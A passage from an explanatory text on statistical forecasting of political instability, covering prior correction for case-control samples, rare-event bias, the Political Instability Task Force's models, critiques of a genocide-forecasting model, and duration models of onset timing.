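Subtracting 2.85 from the constant divides the odds by 17.2. A country-year with a sample score of 0.50 has sample odds of 1, so its true odds are about 0.058 and its true probability is about 0.055. Other scores change as follows.

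| Score in the sample | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.019 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 0.148 |
| 0.90 | 0.343 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 |

The correction turns a score of 0.25, the share of onsets in the sample, into 0.019, their share in the population. The corrected risk doesn't pass 50% until the sample score reaches about 0.95. The correction doesn't change how countries rank, so a forecaster who only wants a ranking can skip it.

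The method requires a value for τ, the true onset rate. Researchers can easily calculate it for past years by counting onsets and countries, but the rate may change in future. Goldstone and colleagues list 35 onsets for 1965 to 1974 and only 17 for 1995 to 2003, when there were more countries. If the true rate had fallen to 1%, a sample score of 0.50 would correspond to a risk of 0.029, about half the figure in the table.

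### The State Failure Task Force's uncorrected forecasts

King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, checked the work of the State Failure Task Force, which later became the Political Instability Task Force. The Task Force began in 1994 at Vice President Al Gore's request, and its reports had attracted attention from the media, academics and policymakers. It had sampled cases and controls but published the sample probabilities as if they were real risks. *State Failure* (King 2005), a blog post about the dispute, gives two examples of this error.

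| Country | Reported probability of failure | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Somalia | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Both corrections divide the odds by about 21. The factor differs from the 17.2 in the worked example because it depends on the shares of onsets in the sample and the population. Brazil's odds are still about three times Somalia's. But a policymaker who read "0.72" would have expected Brazil to fail, when the corrected odds were about eight to one against it.

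The error also changed the meaning of the Task Force's warnings. The Task Force flagged countries with scores above about 0.26. If a missed failure is C times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to warn whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + C). A threshold of 0.25 would suit someone who considers a missed failure three times as bad as a false alarm. After correction, the Task Force's threshold was 0.016, which implies a ratio of about 60. King and Zeng suspect that the Task Force may have meant to choose a ratio of 3. They don't object to 60 itself, and they note that people in the countries at risk might want a higher ratio. They suggest surveying policymakers about the ratio they would accept.

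The critique is less damaging to the Task Force's findings about causes. Its members told King and Zeng that they had sometimes calculated relative risks from odds ratios, which need no correction and closely approximate relative risks when events are rare. If they did so throughout, their published relative risks were more accurate than King and Zeng's comparison suggests, but their probabilities would still have been wrong. King and Zeng also improved the Task Force's model with neural networks and extra predictors, but they considered prior correction the most important change. They judged the Task Force's data the best then available on state failure.

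### Weighting the observations instead

Logistic regression normally uses maximum likelihood, which finds the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. Prior correction fits the model to the sample as it is and adjusts the constant afterwards. Weighting instead makes the sample resemble the population during the fit. The researcher maximises

w₁ · Σ ln(π) over the onsets + w₀ · Σ ln(1 − π) over the controls

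with w₁ = τ/ȳ and w₀ = (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). In the worked example, w₁ is 0.076 and w₀ is 1.308, so each control counts 17.2 times as much as an onset. Among the country-years next to a war, the 95 onsets then count as 7.2 observations and the 114 controls as 149.1, which gives back the true risk of 4.6%.

The two methods give the same result in this example because the model fits the table perfectly. Their results can differ when the model has the wrong form, for instance when risk rises and then falls with democracy but the model assumes a straight line. Prior correction then uses the line that best fits a sample in which a quarter of observations are onsets. Weighting uses a line closer to the best fit for the whole population, so it is more robust to this problem in large samples.

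If the model is right, prior correction gives more precise estimates than weighting, as Wang proves, though King and Zeng say the difference is not large. In King and Zeng's simulations, the standard errors that software normally reports were also badly biased after weighting when the researcher had dropped many controls, so they recommend a robust formula. They prefer prior correction when the researcher is confident of the model's form and predictors, and weighting otherwise. Few political scientists can be very confident of either the form or the predictors, so it seems sensible to try both methods and treat a large difference as a sign that the model is wrong.

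### Matching and the conditional likelihood

A researcher can also choose controls that resemble each onset in certain ways. Goldstone and colleagues match each onset with three stable countries from the same region and year. Many onsets are in Africa, so comparing them with unmatched controls from all over the world would partly mean comparing Africa with Europe.

Conditional logistic regression compares each onset only with the controls matched to it. Suppose four countries form a matched set and country 1 had the onset. The log-odds of an onset in country j are α + β·xⱼ, where α is the same for all four countries and β·xⱼ is the weighted sum of country j's predictors. The likelihood for this set is the probability that country 1 had the onset, given that exactly one of the four countries did.

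The chance that only country 1 has an onset equals its odds, exp(α + β·x₁), times the chance that all four countries stay quiet. The chance for each of the other three has the same form. Dividing the first of these four chances by their sum, the chance that all stay quiet cancels, and so does exp(α):

L = exp(β·x₁) / [exp(β·x₁) + exp(β·x₂) + exp(β·x₃) + exp(β·x₄)]

If the four weighted sums are 2, 1, 0 and 0, L is 7.39/12.11, or about 0.61. A model with no information would give 0.25. The software looks for the β that maximizes the product of these likelihoods across all the matched sets.

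Any trait that the four countries share drops out in the same way as α. Adding 5 to every weighted sum multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(5), so L is still 0.61. The model therefore controls for region and year without estimating a coefficient for each, which would be hard to do precisely with so few onsets. But it can't estimate how much region or year matters.

Researchers could instead match on country, comparing each onset with quiet years in the same place, but the model would then use no data from countries that have always been stable. In a reply to a reader of *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) notes that this kind of model drops every unit without an event.

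The cancellation also explains why conditional scores are not absolute risks. The 0.61 is the chance that country 1 had the onset, given that one of the four did. It would be the same whether onsets in the region occurred in 5% of years or in 0.1%. Prior correction can't fix this directly, because the model has no constant to correct.

To estimate actual risks, Goldstone and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic regression with a separate term for each region, then corrected it for the sampling. With matched data, the correction should account for the share of stable country-years sampled in each region. Sub-Saharan Africa had 49 onsets and the region covering North Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia had 32, from about the same number of eligible stable country-years. Sampling three controls per onset would therefore select about 1.5 times as many stable country-years in sub-Saharan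 Africa as in the other region. A single average correction would make the sub-Saharan risks too low relative to the other region's.

### Bias from having few onsets

Case-control sampling raises estimated probabilities by a known factor. When onsets are few, the maximum likelihood estimates of logistic regression also have a bias that tends to lower those probabilities, even if the researcher keeps every observation. King and Zeng explain this bias by imagining countries lined up by risk. Thousands of quiet years show clearly how far the safe group extends towards the dangerous end. But a handful of onsets will probably include none of the unusual ones in countries that looked safe, so the model places the boundary between the groups too high and underestimates the risk.

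For a simplified model in which only the constant needs estimating, they derive a rough formula:

bias in β₀ ≈ (π̄ − 0.5) / [n · π̄ · (1 − π̄)]

Here n is the number of observations and π̄ the average risk, so n · π̄ is the expected number of onsets. When π̄ is small, the bias is about −1 divided by twice that number. With 20 onsets, the constant is too low by about 0.025 and the odds by about 2.5%, whether the data contain 1,000 observations or 100,000.

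Allison makes the same point in general terms, that the number of events matters, not their share. If events are 2% of observations, a researcher with 20 events among 1,000 observations has a problem, one with 200 among 10,000 may be fine, and one with 2,000 among 100,000 has nothing to worry about. With only 20 events, even a sample of 100,000 may give substantially biased estimates.

King and Zeng's simulations fit this rule well. They compared ordinary logistic regression with their corrected method, using an artificial predictor. Raising this predictor from a fairly low value to a fairly high one multiplies the risk by about seven. The last column below shows the average gap between the two methods' estimates of that multiple. A gap of 100 points is the difference between a multiple of seven and one of six.

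| Observations | Share with an event | Events (approx.) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1% | 6 | 332 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 173 |
| 500 | 2.8% | 14 | 128 |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | 63 |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 30 | 54 |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 56 | 28 |

The gap roughly halves when the number of events doubles, and it is almost as large with 20,000 observations and 30 events as with 1,000 observations and 28 events. King and Zeng conclude that no sample is large enough to escape the problem if events are rare enough. This is true for a fixed sample size, but the number of events is a simpler guide to the size of the gap.

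King and Zeng first estimate the bias in the coefficients and subtract it. They then average the predicted risk over the remaining uncertainty instead of using the single best estimate. Suppose that a country's estimated risk is 2% and that its log-odds could plausibly be 0.5 higher or lower. The risk would then be 3.3% or 1.2%, which averages 2.2%, slightly above the original estimate. The adjusted probabilities are still biased, but in King and Zeng's simulations they were generally closer to the truth than the unadjusted ones.

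Firth's method, also called penalised likelihood, reduces the bias while fitting the model. It maximises

ln L(β) + ½ · ln|I(β)|

where L is the ordinary likelihood and |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data pin down the coefficients. Information is greatest when probabilities are near 0.5, so the second term pulls the estimates away from extremes. King and Zeng found that Firth's method and their own bias correction gave almost identical answers, usually within half a percent.

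Firth's method gives a finite estimate even when a predictor separates the outcomes perfectly. Suppose that all 8 onsets in a sample occurred next to a war, compared with 10 of the 24 controls. The ordinary estimate of the odds ratio is infinite because no onset occurred elsewhere. In a two-by-two table, Firth's method amounts to adding half an observation to each cell, which gives (8.5 × 14.5)/(0.5 × 10.5), or about 23. This estimate is still very uncertain, and Allison warns that the method's p-values and confidence intervals are less reliable than its coefficients. He also suspects that separation is more likely in conditional logistic regression, because it splits the data into small groups.

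Firth's method can also make forecasts of rare onsets slightly too high. With no predictors, it adds half an onset and half a non-onset to the data. If there are 10 onsets in 5,000 country-months, it estimates a risk of 10.5/5,001, about 5% above the observed rate. This hardly matters for judging a predictor, but it slightly worsens calibration.

No correction can make up for having too few onsets. Allison cites a common rule of thumb that a model needs at least ten events for each coefficient. Goldstone and colleagues had usable data for 117 onsets, enough for about eleven coefficients. Beger and colleagues' data cover about 26,000 country-months but include only 45 irregular leadership changes, enough for four coefficients.

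## Case-control studies of political instability

The Political Instability Task Force began in the 1990s with roughly 600 candidate predictors but had enough onsets to estimate only about eleven coefficients. Its members had to shorten the list without keeping predictors that fitted past data only by chance, and it is not obvious how far they succeeded.

### From state failure to political instability

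In 1994 the CIA brought together a group of researchers as the State Failure Task Force. They used open sources, not intelligence reports, but the project had a low profile largely because of its intelligence connections, according to a working paper from the Council on Foreign Relations.

*State Failure Task Force Report* (Esty, Goldstone and colleagues, 1999) describes the first two rounds of the Task Force's work. The Task Force started with 113 crises from 1957 to 1994 and 339 controls. From 600 candidate variables, it chose 75 that experts thought important and that had reasonably complete data. It then kept the 31 that best separated crises from controls when tested one at a time, and tried combinations of up to 14 of them. The best model used only three: infant mortality, trade openness (imports plus exports as a share of GDP) and whether the country was more or less democratic. It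 classified about two-thirds of crises and controls correctly.

The Task Force used infant mortality because it was the most efficient single measure of material living conditions, not because anyone thought it caused coups. Average income worked almost as well. Infant mortality mattered more in democracies, while trade openness mattered more in autocracies. Environmental damage had no direct effect, which Esty and colleagues attributed partly to poor data and partly to effects that depend on how well a state can respond.

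In the second round, the Task Force updated its list to 127 crises, drew new controls and tried neural networks and genetic algorithms alongside logistic regression. All three methods led to the same three predictors and about the same accuracy. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because most of the crises were the same as before. Splitting democracy into three levels was more useful. Partial democracies, which combine elections with autocratic features such as a nearly unconstrained president, were about three times as likely to fail as other states with similar infant mortality and trade.

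By its fourth round, the group had renamed itself the Political Instability Task Force. The Wilson Center's *Political Instability Task Force*, a summary of a briefing by Task Force members, reported that weak democracies with winner-take-all politics faced up to 30 times the risk of strong democracies or closed autocracies. The multiple rose from 3 to 30 mainly because the Task Force had identified a narrower, higher-risk group within the partial democracies. Trade openness was still a listed risk factor then, but not in the 2010 article.

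| | First round | Second round | 2010 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onsets analysed | 113 | 127 | 117 |
| Regime categories | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Other predictors | Infant mortality, trade openness | Infant mortality, trade openness | Infant mortality, neighbours at war, discrimination |
| Accuracy | About two-thirds | About two-thirds | About 80% |

### Building the 2010 model

Goldstone and colleagues built their samples in five steps.

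1. They removed 24 of their 141 episodes, those in newly independent countries and those that began too early, because they had no reliable data from two years before the onset. This left 117.
2. For each onset, they drew three controls at random from the same region and year. A control had to be stable for at least seven years: the year of observation, the two years before it and the four years after it.
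3. They measured the predictors two years before the onset. For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, they used data from 1967 for all four countries, and the three controls had to be stable from 1965 to 1971.
4. They repeated the draw to get three separate sets of 351 controls, and tested every candidate model on all three.
5. They fitted a conditional logistic regression, ranked the country-years by score and chose the cut point at which the model misclassified equal shares of onsets and controls.

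The results barely changed across the three control sets, which rules out a lucky draw of controls. However, all three comparisons use the same 117 onsets, which provide most of the information, so a predictor that fit those onsets by chance would appear to predict well in all three.

Goldstone and colleagues judged predictors mainly by whether they helped to separate stable countries from unstable ones, and dropped statistically significant variables that did not. Nothing they tried did better than a model with four predictors, although they had expected to need many variables, rates of change, interactions, and separate models for different kinds of instability.

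### Regime type and the other predictors

The most important predictor is regime type. Earlier studies usually measured it with the Polity scale, often treating everything in the middle as one category called "anocracy". Very different regimes can get the same middling score, so Goldstone and colleagues defined five categories by combining two of the scale's components, how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how competitive its political participation is.

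- Full autocracies have no effective contest for the top office and repress participation. Examples are North Korea and Saudi Arabia.
- Partial autocracies either hold competitive elections while tightly controlling participation, as apartheid-era South Africa did, or allow participation but not a real contest for the top office, as in Jordan.
- Partial democracies without factionalism elect their leaders competitively and do not effectively repress opposition, but their elections are not fully free and fair or their participation is not fully open and well established.
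- Partial democracies with factionalism have the same institutions, but polarised blocs pursue their own narrow interests and refuse to compromise. Venezuela in the early 2000s is an example.
- Full democracies combine free and fair elections with open, well-established participation. They include Costa Rica and Mongolia as well as the rich democracies.

The model uses the logarithm of infant mortality, relative to the world average for the year. The third predictor is whether at least four bordering states have a major civil or ethnic conflict. The fourth is whether the state severely discriminates, politically or economically, against any minority in the Minorities at Risk data set.

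The table gives the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The ratios for regime types are relative to full autocracy, and the ratio for infant mortality compares a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th.

| Predictor | All onsets | Civil wars | Adverse regime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 (2.5–16) | 7.0 (2.1–24) | 17 (3.2–94) |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 (13.5–101) | 28.5 (6.9–118) | 157 (21–1,164) |
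| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 (2.2–18) | 2.7 (0.6–12) | 13 (2.2–80) |
| Full democracy | 2.7 (0.7–10) | 1.7 (0.3–10) | 3.5 (0.4–30) |
| Infant mortality | 6.6 (2.9–15) | 4.2 (1.8–9.6) | 4.6 (1.3–16) |
| Four or more neighbours in conflict | 22 (3.4–142) | 16.7 (3.4–83) | 1.1 (0.1–20) |
| State-led discrimination | 1.9 (1.1–3.5) | 3.2 (1.6–6.6) | 0.6 (0.2–2.0) |
| Onsets in the sample | 117 | 65 | 49 |
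| Onsets classified correctly | 80.3% | 80.0% | 87.8% |
| Controls classified correctly | 81.8% | 81.0% | 87.8% |

If a matched set contains one factional partial democracy and three full autocracies that are otherwise alike, and exactly one of the four has an onset, an odds ratio of 36.9 implies a 36.9/(36.9 + 3), or 92%, chance that it is the partial democracy. To estimate absolute risk, we have to assume a baseline. If the autocracies' risk were 0.3% a year, the partial democracy's would be about 10%. The confidence interval around that figure runs from 4% to 23%, so we can be fairly sure that such regimes are much less stable than full autocracies, but we can't say precisely how much less.

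Other intervals are wide because they are estimated from few onsets. Only 11 of the 117 onsets occurred in countries with four or more neighbours in conflict. The model for adverse regime changes estimates seven coefficients from 49 onsets, fewer than the usual rule of ten events per coefficient, so its odds ratio of 157 should not be taken literally. It still seems clear that discrimination predicts civil wars better than it predicts the fall of democracies.

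The model's accuracy also depends surprisingly little on the forecast's lead time. It was slightly more accurate with predictors from one year before the onset, and still 75% accurate with predictors from four years before. This is useful for long-range planning, but it suggests that the model mostly identifies fragile countries and is of little help in predicting when instability will begin.

Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, gives the example of The Gambia, which was poor and had a type of regime associated with instability. The model consistently rated it unstable, yet its democracy lasted from 1970 to 1994. Its government depended partly on re-exports and smuggling, which were profitable because its neighbours used an overvalued currency backed by France. Senegal closed the border in 1993, France devalued the currency by half in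 January 1994, and the army took power that July. The model correctly identified The Gambia as weak, but nothing in it could have predicted that the government would fall in 1994.

### What the risk scores mean

Goldstone and colleagues divided each matched sample into tenths by estimated risk. In the top tenth, 87% of country-years were followed by an onset two years later. The share was 61% in the next tenth, then 44% and 26%, and zero in the bottom two.

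Goldstone showed the same chart to policymakers and said it showed that roughly 90% of countries in the top tenth have a crisis within two years. For such a country, he said, analysts should start by assuming the model's forecast is right. But these percentages come from the case-control sample, and prior correction would reduce 87% to about 28%. Even 28% is too high for the top tenth of all countries, because onsets make up a much larger share of the case-control sample, which makes its top tenth a more select group. In the worldwide test on 1995 to 2004, the top tenth contained 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11%.

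Another estimate in the 2010 article fits the lower figure. Goldstone and colleagues calculated how long countries stay stable after entering the top tenth, and found that almost half have an onset within five years and nearly 70% within ten. A constant risk of 11% a year would produce 45% and 70%. They also warn that the raw scores are not risks, and they use corrected coefficients in their worldwide test. So the Task Force had learned from King and Zeng's critique, but policymakers still received the uncorrected percentages.

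Goldstone makes a related mistake, ignoring the base rate, in an otherwise sensible argument for combining the model with expert judgment. He reasons that if a model and an expert are each 80% accurate and err independently, both will be wrong only 4% of the time, so a warning on which they agree will be correct 96% of the time. At a base rate of 1.9%, however, they would agree on a correct warning in 1.2% of country-years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.019) and on a false one in 3.9% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.981), so only about 24% of joint warnings would be correct. That would still be more than three times the precision of the model alone, but it assumes independent errors. Expert and model errors are probably correlated, since both kinds of forecast are based on poverty, divided elites and angry minorities.

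### The test on 1995 to 2004

The article's most impressive evidence is a worldwide test in which Goldstone and colleagues imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994. They estimated the coefficients from sample data up to that year and ranked all eligible countries for 1995 using their traits in 1993. They then added the data for 1995, re-estimated the coefficients and ranked countries for 1996, repeating the process through 2004. The test covered all countries except small ones, those less than two years old and those already in an episode of instability.

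The top fifth included 18 of the 21 onsets, and about 7% of the warnings came true. The other 995 country-years had 3 onsets, or 0.3%, so the risk was about 24 times as high in country-years with a warning. None of the onsets occurred in the bottom two-fifths.

The model's accuracy in the matched samples may be overstated, partly because controls had to stay stable for four years after the year of observation. A forecaster working in real time cannot know which countries will do so. The rule also excludes some of the hardest cases, which should make stable and unstable states easier to tell apart. For example, a country that was stable in 1967 but collapsed in 1970 could not be a control for 1967, though it may already have looked fragile.

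Excluding the hard cases seems to have mattered little. The worldwide test included them, and its false-alarm rate was 19%, compared with 18% in the matched sample. The coefficients still reflect some hindsight, because the controls for an onset in 1994 had to stay stable until 1996, which an analyst in 1994 could not have checked. But this affects only the last few controls in each year's sample, so it is unlikely to have changed the rankings much.

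The choice of predictors is a more serious problem. Re-estimating the coefficients every year keeps later data out of them, but not out of the choice of predictors. Goldstone and colleagues chose the predictors using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. They also used these data to settle the details. For example, they tried several ways of counting neighbours in conflict and kept the threshold of four because it gave the greatest accuracy.

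An analyst actually working in the mid-1990s would have had a different model. The Task Force's best model at the time relied on trade openness and whether a country was a democracy or an autocracy, and it was correct about two-thirds of the time. When Goldstone and colleagues later added trade openness to their final model, it was insignificant.

Only four onsets in the test were new to the Task Force when it updated its list: Guinea in 2000, and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The model placed three of them in the top fifth. We would expect about one by chance, so this is encouraging, but three out of four is compatible with a true recall anywhere between about 19% and 99%.

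### Whether factionalism already contains violence

The model depends heavily on its factionalism category, and Vreeland (2008) argues in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* that this category partly measures what it is supposed to predict. Polity's coding rules describe factional competition as intense, hostile and often violent, with extreme cases that may involve rival governments or civil war. Earlier research had found that countries in the middle of the Polity scale were more prone to civil war, but this relationship disappeared when Vreeland removed the components of the scale that include the factional category. On this view, the earlier finding shows that political violence leads to civil war, not that intermediate political institutions do.

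Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding direct measures of civil violence and protest to their model. If factionalism were only a stand-in for unrest, its odds ratio should have fallen sharply. It did not change significantly, and neither did the other regime coefficients or the model's accuracy. They concluded that the factionalism category captures polarised relations among elites, not violence.

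The reply is good evidence but not decisive. If its measures of unrest miss much of the low-level violence that Polity's coders noticed, factionalism could still reflect that violence. The model's estimates for partial democracies without factionalism don't settle the matter either. Their odds ratio for civil war is 2.7 and not significant in the main results, as Vreeland would expect, but 7.7 and significant in a second analysis with 64 civil war onsets instead of 65 and slightly fewer controls. The estimate is too sensitive to a small change in the data to support either side.

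The dispute matters more for explanation than for forecasting, because a forecaster can use low-level violence as a warning sign if someone records it before the onset. The danger for a forecaster is that a coder who knows a country later fell into civil war may be quicker to describe its earlier politics as factional. Adding measures of unrest to the model would not reveal this bias. The only way to rule it out is to use codes fixed before the outcome was known.

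Yearly codes can also be out of date. According to Goldstone, the model rated Thailand as stable because the 2005 data listed it as a full democracy, a label that no longer fitted after the opposition boycotted the April 2006 election. The army took power later that year.

### Fearon and Laitin's variables, and neural networks

In their influential 2003 study, *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, James Fearon and David Laitin argued that civil wars break out where conditions favour rebels over the state, for instance where the state is poor, the population large and the terrain mountainous. Goldstone and colleagues compared Fearon and Laitin's variables with their own by estimating new coefficients for both sets on the same 115 onsets and 335 controls.

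| Share classified correctly (onsets / controls) | Fearon and Laitin's variables | Task Force model |
|---|---|---|
| All onsets | 71% / 71% | 82% / 82% |
| Civil wars | 69% / 69% | 81% / 79% |
| Adverse regime changes | 79% / 80% | 88% / 88% |

Averaged over the three control sets, a model using Fearon and Laitin's variables misclassified 32 onsets and 95 controls, while the Task Force's model misclassified 21 onsets and 60 controls. Of Fearon and Laitin's ten variables, only income, population and the two for regime type were significant. Mountains, oil, ethnic diversity and religious diversity were not.

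Most of the gap probably comes from how the two models measure regime type. Income in Fearon and Laitin's model and infant mortality in the Task Force's have almost identical odds ratios, 7.2 and 7.1. But Fearon and Laitin's single category for regimes between autocracy and democracy has an odds ratio of 5.3, while the Task Force's category for factional partial democracies has one of 37.5. If Vreeland is right about the factional code, part of the Task Force model's advantage comes from information about violence that Fearon and Laitin's model lacks.

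The comparison also favours the Task Force because Goldstone and colleagues had searched for the variables that worked best on these same onsets, while Fearon and Laitin had chosen theirs to explain civil wars in a different data set. One of Fearon and Laitin's variables, mountainous terrain, doesn't change over time, so it was unlikely to help predict an onset two years ahead. An advantage of ten percentage points is large enough that some of it would probably survive on new data, but this test can't show how much.

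Neural networks, which can learn complicated curves and interactions, did not substantially improve on the simple model. King and Zeng, however, did get better forecasts from neural networks with the Task Force's earlier data. One likely reason is that the five regime categories already capture the most important curve, the rise and fall of risk between autocracy and democracy, which leaves less for a network to learn. The small number of onsets also limits what a flexible method can learn. Goldstone and colleagues found that replacing their categories with continuous measures didn't help either.

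The model was slightly more accurate within sub-Saharan Africa alone, averaging 85%. So it does more than separate poor regions from rich ones, which by itself could make a global model look accurate.

### Forecasting genocide

Researchers can also use a case-control study for the narrower question of whether violence in an already unstable country will turn into mass murder. Harff (2003) studied this for the Task Force in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*. The CIA commissioned the work in 1998 after an initiative by President Clinton on early warning of genocide. Because genocides and politicides nearly always follow a war or regime collapse, Harff left out stable countries, which are easy to distinguish from countries like Rwanda.

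Harff compared 35 episodes of instability that led to genocide or politicide with 91 that did not. The final six-predictor model correctly classified 26 of the 35 (74%) and 66 of the 91 (73%), with an AUC of 0.83. The nine cases of genocide or politicide it missed included Chile in 1973 and Uganda in 1972. These accuracy figures were calculated on the data used to fit the model.

Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found a flaw in when Harff measured the predictors. For episodes of instability with a genocide, Harff used the year before the killing began, which could be long after the instability started. For the other episodes, Harff used one year from around the start of the instability. The model was therefore never fitted to distinguish the year before a genocide from an earlier, quieter year in the same episode, which a forecaster has to do during a civil war.

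The probabilities are also too high if we read them as yearly risks. Genocides began in fewer than 3.5% of the thousand or more country-years of instability, but genocide onsets make up 28% of Harff's observations. Hazlett calculates that the model would predict about eight times too many genocides. It gives an unstable country with all six risk factors a probability of 0.90, which can't be the chance of a genocide in the next year. Only Iraq had all six in 2001. Prior correction would not fully fix the model, because the controls were not a random sample of the years without a genocide.

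Hazlett instead measured every episode in the year before the instability began, using information a forecaster would have at the time. The model then estimates the chance of a genocide at any point in the episode. The table shows how the p-values changed. A p-value is the chance of finding an association at least as strong as the one observed if the predictor had no real effect.

| Predictor | Odds ratio in Harff's model | p-value, Harff | p-value, Hazlett's timing |
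|---|---|---|---|
| Low trade openness | 2.6 | <0.01 | 0.001 |
| Autocracy | 3.4 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Upheaval in the past 15 years | 1.7 | 0.05 | 0.065 |
| Ruling ideology that excludes some groups | 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.022 |
| Earlier genocide | 3.4 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.6 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Four of the six predictors are still supported, but the evidence for earlier genocide and a minority elite nearly disappears. Advocacy groups and a prominent American task force on genocide prevention had included both among the "warning signs" they took from Harff's work. Earlier genocide may matter more than the new result suggests, since the data omit genocides before 1955. But the evidence for both predictors was never strong, because their p-values were 0.09 and the data included only 35 genocides.

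Hazlett also built a model of the risk of genocide in the next year, using data from successive years of instability. The variables that helped predict when a genocide would begin differed from those that helped predict whether one would happen at all.

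## How duration models estimate the timing of an onset

Hazlett used one model to estimate whether a genocide would happen and another to estimate when. A split-population duration model estimates both together. It extends the ordinary duration model, in which the outcome is the time until an event. Medical researchers developed the ordinary model to study how long patients survive.

### Spells and censoring

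A spell is a period in which a country has no onset. It starts after the previous onset, or when the country comes into existence, and lasts until the next onset. *Splitting It Up* (Beger, Hill and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with coups from 1960 to 2000.

| Country | Spell | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1960–1975 | 16 | Coup |
| Portugal | 1976–2000 | 25 | Still running when the data ended |
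| Canada | 1960–2000 | 41 | Still running when the data ended |

The last two spells are right-censored, meaning the data end before the spells do. We know that Canada went at least 41 years without a coup, but not how long the spell will last. Leaving out right-censored spells would make coups look far more common than they are, because long spells are the most likely to be unfinished when the data end.

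Portugal's first spell is left-censored because it began before 1960, so the count of 16 years is too short. Beger and colleagues faced this problem with their monthly data on leaders, which start in March 2001. If every count had started then, the United States and Serbia would have had the same count in 2004, even though Serbia's Slobodan Milošević had fallen from power only in October 2000. They used older records to count from 1955, but 25 countries, including Canada and Japan, had no irregular leadership change in the whole period, so their spells are still left-censored.

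### Survival, density and hazard

Three functions describe how long spells last:

- The survival function S(t) is the chance that a spell lasts longer than t.
- The density f(t) is the rate at which spells end at time t, as a share of all spells that began.
- The hazard h(t) is the rate at which spells end at time t, as a share of those that have lasted that long. It equals f(t)/S(t).

Suppose 1,000 spells begin, 550 are still running after 60 months, and between five and six end in the next month. The density is about 0.55% a month and the hazard about 1%. Forecasters need the hazard because they are asking about countries whose spells are still running.

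To estimate the model, we multiply together the probabilities of everything observed. A spell that ended in an onset contributes f(t). A right-censored spell contributes S(t), since we know only that it lasted longer than t. If the hazard is a constant λ, then S(t) = exp(−λt) and f(t) = λ·exp(−λt). With d onsets and M months of observation in total, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ln L = d · ln(λ) − λ · M

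which is highest at λ = d/M. This is simply the base rate, or 0.17% a month in Beger and colleagues' data. A duration model becomes more useful when the hazard can change with time and with the predictors.

The Weibull model is a common way to let it change with time. Its survival function and hazard are

S(t) = exp[−(λt)^α]

h(t) = αλ(λt)^(α − 1)

The hazard falls over time if the shape parameter α is below 1, stays constant if α = 1, and rises if α is above 1. With λ = 0.01, the monthly hazard changes as follows.

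| Months since the last onset | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.52% |
| 60 | 0.65% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 120 | 0.46% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A falling hazard would fit a country where new governments are fragile and gradually secure their hold on power, while a rising hazard would fit one where grievances build up. The outbreaks of violence that Mueller and Rauh study clearly show a falling hazard. The log-logistic model, the main alternative in *Splitting It Up*, also allows a hazard that rises to a peak and then falls.

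Predictors enter through λ = exp(−xβ), where xβ is their weighted sum. The expected wait for an onset increases with xβ, so a predictor with a negative coefficient shortens it. In one of Beger, Hill and colleagues' coup models, military rule has a coefficient of −1.13, which cuts the expected wait to about a third (exp(−1.13) ≈ 0.32) among countries that are at risk.

### Why a yearly logit is also a duration model

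Most political scientists use logistic regression (logit) on country-years instead of working with spells. Beck, Katz and Tucker showed in *Beyond Ordinary Logit* (1997) that country-year data are duration data grouped into years. Their paper appeared in a journal in 1998 as *Taking Time Seriously*.

Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the chances of an onset in the first, second and third year of a spell, given none earlier. These chances are yearly hazards. If the onset comes in the third year, the data have three rows for this spell, coded 0, 0 and 1, and the logit likelihood for them is

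(1 − P₁) · (1 − P₂) · P₃

Let Pₜ be the probability of an onset in year t, given that none has occurred earlier in the spell. A spell that ends with an onset in its third year has likelihood (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)P₃, the probability of getting through two years and then having an onset. This is the yearly version of f(3). If the spell is still running after three years, the last factor is (1 − P₃) instead, and the product is S(3). The logit and the duration model therefore have the same likelihood, and a right-censored spell is coded as zero in every year.

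An ordinary logit has no term for the time since the last event, so the hazard can change only if the predictors do. Beck and colleagues add a separate constant κₜ for each year since the last event:

ln[Pₜ/(1 − Pₜ)] = xβ + κₜ

A smooth curve through the κₜ works as well, and a standard test shows whether the data need either. The exact yearly version of the popular Cox model, in which predictors multiply a baseline hazard of any shape, has a slightly different formula:

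Pₜ = 1 − exp[−exp(xβ + κₜ)]

The difference hardly matters for rare events. When xβ + κₜ is −4, for example, the logit gives a risk of 1.80% and the Cox version 1.81%.

Leaving out time can change a study's conclusions. Beck and colleagues reanalysed Oneal and Russett's data on disputes between 827 pairs of states from 1951 to 1985, in which both trade and democracy had appeared to promote peace. Once they controlled for how long each pair had been at peace, the effect of trade shrank to a fifth of its size and was no longer significant, while the effect of democracy barely changed. Oneal and Russett had also counted each year of a dispute as a new dispute. Beck and colleagues found that trade shortened disputes but was unrelated to whether they began.

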